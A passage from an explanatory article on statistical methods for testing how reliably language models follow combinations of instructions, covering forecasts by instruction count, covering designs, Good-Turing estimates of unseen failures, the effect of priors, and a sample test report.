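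The tester also has to decide whether the average describes these 300 requests or all requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Predicting how a model will do on untested combinations requires generalized accuracy. Its confidence interval is wider, because another draw would have produced easier or harder requests. In the comparison of 22 models summarized in NIST's *New Report*, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

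### Forecasting from the number of instructions

A tester can also fit a formula to the results for some combinations and use it to predict the rest. *When Instructions Multiply*, by Harada and colleagues, tests this on two benchmarks. ManyIFEval adds one to ten instructions, from a pool of 15 types, to each of 216 writing tasks. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules, such as a limit of 79 characters per line, to each of 500 programming tasks. The tasks stay the same as instructions are added, so a fall in the pass rate can't be due to harder tasks. The researchers removed instructions that tend to conflict and those that models rarely follow even alone, so the predictions apply only to fairly easy, compatible instructions.

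Programs check whether each instruction was followed. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a judge instead, the share of responses marked as following all ten instructions was 66%, compared with 21% when programs did the checking. A forecasting formula cannot correct a grading error that large.

All ten models in the study did worse as instructions were added. For six of them, the researchers fitted formulas to about half of the prompts and forecast the all-pass rate on the other half. The two halves had no tasks in common. They also had no combinations in common among the ManyIFEval prompts with five instructions and the StyleMBPP prompts with three, which makes these the clearest tests of unseen combinations. (With six style rules there is only one possible combination, so the forecast for six rules can't involve a new one.)

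The simplest estimator multiplies the pass rates of the individual instructions, as the independence baseline does. Each rate can come from prompts that contain only that instruction or from prompts with the same load as the combination being forecast.

The beta-binomial estimator, also used in the calculation for Vasileva's data, treats all instructions as interchangeable. It assumes that each prompt has its own pass probability, drawn from a bell-shaped or skewed curve, so some prompts are easier overall than others. It also assumes that the average pass probability doesn't fall as the load rises.

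The third estimator, a logistic regression, uses only the number of instructions, n:

log-odds(all pass) = a + b × n.

A fit to GPT-4o's published rates on ManyIFEval puts the log-odds of following every instruction at roughly 2.2 − 0.36n, where n is the number of instructions. Each added instruction therefore lowers the odds of doing so by about 30%. The formula predicts success rates of 60% with five instructions and 20% with ten. The actual rates were 57% and 21%.

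The table gives the average error of each estimator in percentage points.

| Estimator | ManyIFEval, 5 instructions | ManyIFEval, 10 instructions | StyleMBPP, 3 rules | StyleMBPP, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product of pass rates measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| product of pass rates at the same load | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| logistic regression on the number | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
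| logistic regression on the number and types | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The researchers put the logistic regression's error at about 10%, which is cautious given these averages. Including which instructions a prompt contained as an input improved its predictions very little.

Measuring each instruction alone gives poor forecasts because it misses the effect of adding more instructions to the prompt. Multiplying pass rates works well when they are measured with the same number of instructions as the combination being estimated. GPT-4o passed 85% of individual checks with ten instructions, and 0.85^10 is 20%, almost exactly its rate of passing all ten. Multiplication predicted whole-prompt results poorly in Vasileva's data, where some responses failed nearly every check at once. Independence may be a fair assumption when few responses fail this way, but a tester should check it for each model.

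Predicting the rate at a load higher than any in the data is harder. The logistic regression predicted the rate for ten instructions with an average error of 3 points when it had data on up to nine, 9 points with data on up to seven, and 15 points with data on up to five. Vasileva also had data close to the target, fitting a curve to loads of one to eight and checking it on nine to twelve.

The forecasts need little data. For GPT-4o, about 500 responses were enough on ManyIFEval and about 300 on StyleMBPP, which is 50 tasks for each number of instructions. More responses barely reduced the error.

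### Why the number says nothing about a pair

A formula with no information about particular instructions can predict averages because, in random combinations, the load determines how often each pair turns up. Whatever harm a bad pair does is already part of the average at that load. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on StyleMBPP may be an example:

| Style rules in the prompt | Prompts where Claude followed every rule | Prompts that avoid one particular pair of rules |
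|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 48% | 60% |
| 5 | 29% | 33% |
| 6 | 1% | 0% |

The last column shows what would happen if one pair always failed and everything else passed. The actual results are close to it but slightly lower. Claude kept to the line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time alongside the other five. The researchers attribute this to the number of rules. A clash with one rule would explain it equally well, and that rule may be the one requiring a licence notice, because the notice's long sentences could easily exceed 79 characters. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

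If two rules always fail together, a forecast of 48% for four rules would be right on average but wrong for nearly every individual prompt, because prompts containing that pair would always fail and the rest would usually pass. The forecast would also be wrong for a company whose users tend to choose those two rules together.

### A triple that random prompts miss

Looking for bad combinations requires a different kind of test. Suppose that, of the writing assistant's ten constraints, one triple always causes a failure. A four-constraint prompt contains four of the 120 triples, so the bad one appears in 1 of 30 random prompts on average. The chance that 50 random prompts all miss it is

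(29/30)^50 = 18%.

A covering design of 30 prompts, each with four of the ten constraints, can include every triple exactly once. If the constraints are numbered 0 to 9, the first three prompts are {0, 1, 3, 4}, {0, 1, 2, 6} and {0, 2, 4, 7}. Adding 1 to every number, with 9 becoming 0, gives three more prompts, and doing this nine times in total gives all 30. By the Schönheim bound, no smaller set of four-constraint prompts can include every triple.

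The design is certain to reveal the triple only if the triple fails every time. If it fails in 30% of responses, one run of the design has a 30% chance of revealing it, compared with 26% for 30 random prompts. The guarantee also doesn't extend to larger sets, because the design includes only 30 of the 210 possible sets of four constraints and no set of five.

The tester shouldn't report the failure rate on these 30 prompts as the average failure rate, because the design gives every triple equal weight, even those that users rarely choose.

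### Failures seen only once

The held-out requests can also provide a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose 24 of 300 responses fail, and the tester sorts the failures into nine types, such as "commas inside bullet points". One type occurs eight times, and the others five, three, two, two, one, one, one and one. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is

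chance that the next request reveals a new type of failure ≈ f1 / n,

where f1 is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of responses. Here it is 4/300, or 1.3%.

This works because if one of the 300 responses is picked at random, its failure type will be missing from the other 299 only if it is one of the four types seen once. The chance of picking such a response is 4/300. The next request the tester draws will be compared with 300 responses instead of 299, so its chance of producing a new failure type is about the same.

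*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of random inputs. The name comes from a comparison with ecology, where the species a survey finds only once or twice give the best clue to how many it missed. In a test of a JPEG image library, 447 paths through the code had each occurred exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a full day, that chance was below one in a million.

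*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses this estimate to study facts that appear only once in training data, gives a guaranteed margin of error that holds with 95% probability for a chosen sample size, provided that the draws are independent. With 300 responses, that margin is 30 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful here. Reducing it to one point takes about 260,000 responses. The typical error is much smaller than the guaranteed margin. Chance could easily have produced two or six types instead of four, so the 1.3% estimate is better read as roughly 1% to 2%.

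The method also depends on several conditions:

- The chance of drawing each type must stay the same throughout. A tester who sees a comma failure and then writes more prompts about commas can't use those prompts in the estimate.
- The same input should always belong to the same type. Böhme suggests treating random events inside a program as part of the input. For a language model, a draw would then be a request together with one random response to it.
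- Each response must belong to one type. If a response breaks two constraints, the tester can make that pair of violations a type of its own.
- The tester needs a consistent way to sort failures. Splitting one type into several creates more types that occur once, and so raises the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its own estimates as upper bounds for this reason, because its sorting method keeps paraphrases apart.

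The result holds only for the kinds of request the tester draws. If the sample has no requests in German, the estimate doesn't cover failures that occur only in German. If the tester finds no failures, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, but the 1% bound still applies.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound for the number of missing types, f1²/(2 × f2), where f2 is the number of types seen exactly twice. Here the bound is 16/4 = 4, so at least four types probably remain. Such estimates are hard to check for a large program because no one can list every path it could take. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to measure their reliability.

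Neither formula estimates how serious a new failure would be. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by the harm it could do. This is sensible for combinations the tester can list, but not for types of failure that no one has seen.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

If no test prompt contained five constraints, the results can't show whether some set of five always fails. To estimate that risk, the tester needs a prior, which is an assumption about what is likely before seeing any results. Software testers have a prior called the interaction rule, under which most failures require only one or two parameter values and very few require more than four.

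As an example of combining the prior with the results, suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has one bad combination, a set of constraints that always causes a failure. The tester assumes that the number of constraints in it follows the earlier web browser data, in which 95% of failures needed one to three conditions, 2% needed four and 3% needed five or six. The tester then runs the 30-prompt design and finds no such combination.

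The results rule out everything up to triples. They also rule out 30 of the 210 sets of four, which leaves 6/7 of that possibility, and they say nothing about larger sets. The share of the prior that survives is

0.02 × 6/7 + 0.03 = 4.7%.

The chance that a bad combination exists is now 0.047 / (1 + 0.047), or 4.5%. Other priors give very different answers:

| Assumed number of constraints needed | Chance of a bad combination after the test, if 50% before | The same, if 90% before |
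|---|---|---|
| as in medical devices | 0.8% | 7% |
| as in the web browser | 4.5% | 30% |
| as in network security software | 10% | 51% |
| one to ten, all equally likely | 41% | 86% |

The same clean result can therefore mean a risk of less than 1% or of 86%. If the bad combination causes a failure in only 30% of responses, the browser figure rises from 4.5% to 23%, because testing each prompt with a single response could easily miss even a bad pair.

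The prior matters much less for the average failure rate. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) combines prior assumptions with random tests of ordinary software. With this method, a tester who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of 0.33% after 300 passes with no failures. A tester who starts by expecting 5%, with the confidence that 100 earlier tests would give, should expect 1.25%. After 3,000 passes, both estimates are close to zero, at 0.03% and 0.16%. But tests of four-constraint prompts can't rule out a failure that needs five constraints, however many pass.

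There is little basis for choosing among the priors in the table. The software data come from programs with branches, which language models don't have. Testing also finds the simple faults first, according to slides from SBA Research (2019), and developers have already trained and tested their models on many common pairs. The remaining failures may therefore take more constraints to trigger than the software data suggest.

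Experiments in engineering might be a better guide, because their outcomes are quantities, like the failure rates of a language model. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, analysed 113 data sets from such experiments and found that interactions between two factors tend to make increases in the outcome larger and decreases smaller. This pattern gives contradictory predictions for instructions. If the outcome is the failure rate, two harmful instructions should do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, but if the outcome is the pass rate, they should do less.

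It is therefore best to estimate the risk with at least two priors, one of them flat, and to report all the results. If they differ as much as they do here, testing larger sets of constraints can narrow the gap, starting with sets whose constraints compete for the same feature of the response.

### A sample report

A report on the writing assistant might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the worst combination is the one traced in the earlier example.

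| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | model version, date of the test, settings, exact wording of the ten instructions |
| Constraints tested together | all 45 pairs, all 120 triples, 30 of 210 sets of four (14%), no larger sets |
| Responses per prompt in the design | 20, each on a different topic |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | 8.0% (24 of 300 held-out requests), 95% interval 5.4% to 11.6% |
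| Chance that the next request reveals a new type of failure | about 1.3% |
| Worst confirmed combination | bullets raise comma failures from 18.5% to 35.5%; interval for the increase, 8 to 26 points |
| Chance that an untested set of four or more always fails | from under 1% to 41%, depending on the prior, if the chance of a bad combination was 50% beforehand |
| Assumptions | users combine options as in last month's log; the topics are typical; the verifiers are accurate; the 300 requests are independent |

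The design's total coverage of sets of four would be 91% by NIST's measure, because that measure also counts settings with some of the four constraints off. The 14% figure is more useful for knowing which instructions the model has had to follow together.

With 20 responses per prompt, each triple appears in 20 responses, so a triple that causes failures at a rate of 14% or more had at least a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Weaker effects could have gone unnoticed. The report should state this limit next to the coverage figures, because "all 120 triples" suggests a stronger guarantee than the test provides.

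An update to the model makes every result in the table out of date, though the prompts remain useful. The pairs that interfere differ between models, so an update can fix the comma problem and create another. A provider may also change the model behind a product without changing its name. After any update, the tester should rerun the design and the worst combinations, and draw new held-out requests if anyone has used the old ones to improve the product. The tester should do the same when an instruction is reworded or a new limit is placed on output length.

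The average also does not describe users who look for failures on purpose. A failing triple that occurs in one ordinary request in 1,000 hardly affects the 8%, but someone who tries random sets of four constraints will find it after 30 attempts on average, and within 89 attempts 95% of the time. Once that person shares it, others can trigger the failure with every request. If such failures could do real harm, the company should pay people to search for bad combinations before releasing the product, and keep their results separate from the random sample.

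Ordinary users change their habits too, and a company can detect this from its request log. If 300 of the last 10,000 requests contain a combination that appears only once in the log, the Good-Turing estimate is that about 3% of the next requests will contain a combination the log doesn't have. A rise in that share means the old weights no longer fit. NIST staff argued in March 2026 that AI systems need monitoring in use as well as evaluation before release. Where a program can check the constraints, a company can do this monitoring by running the verifiers on live responses and recording which combinations fail.
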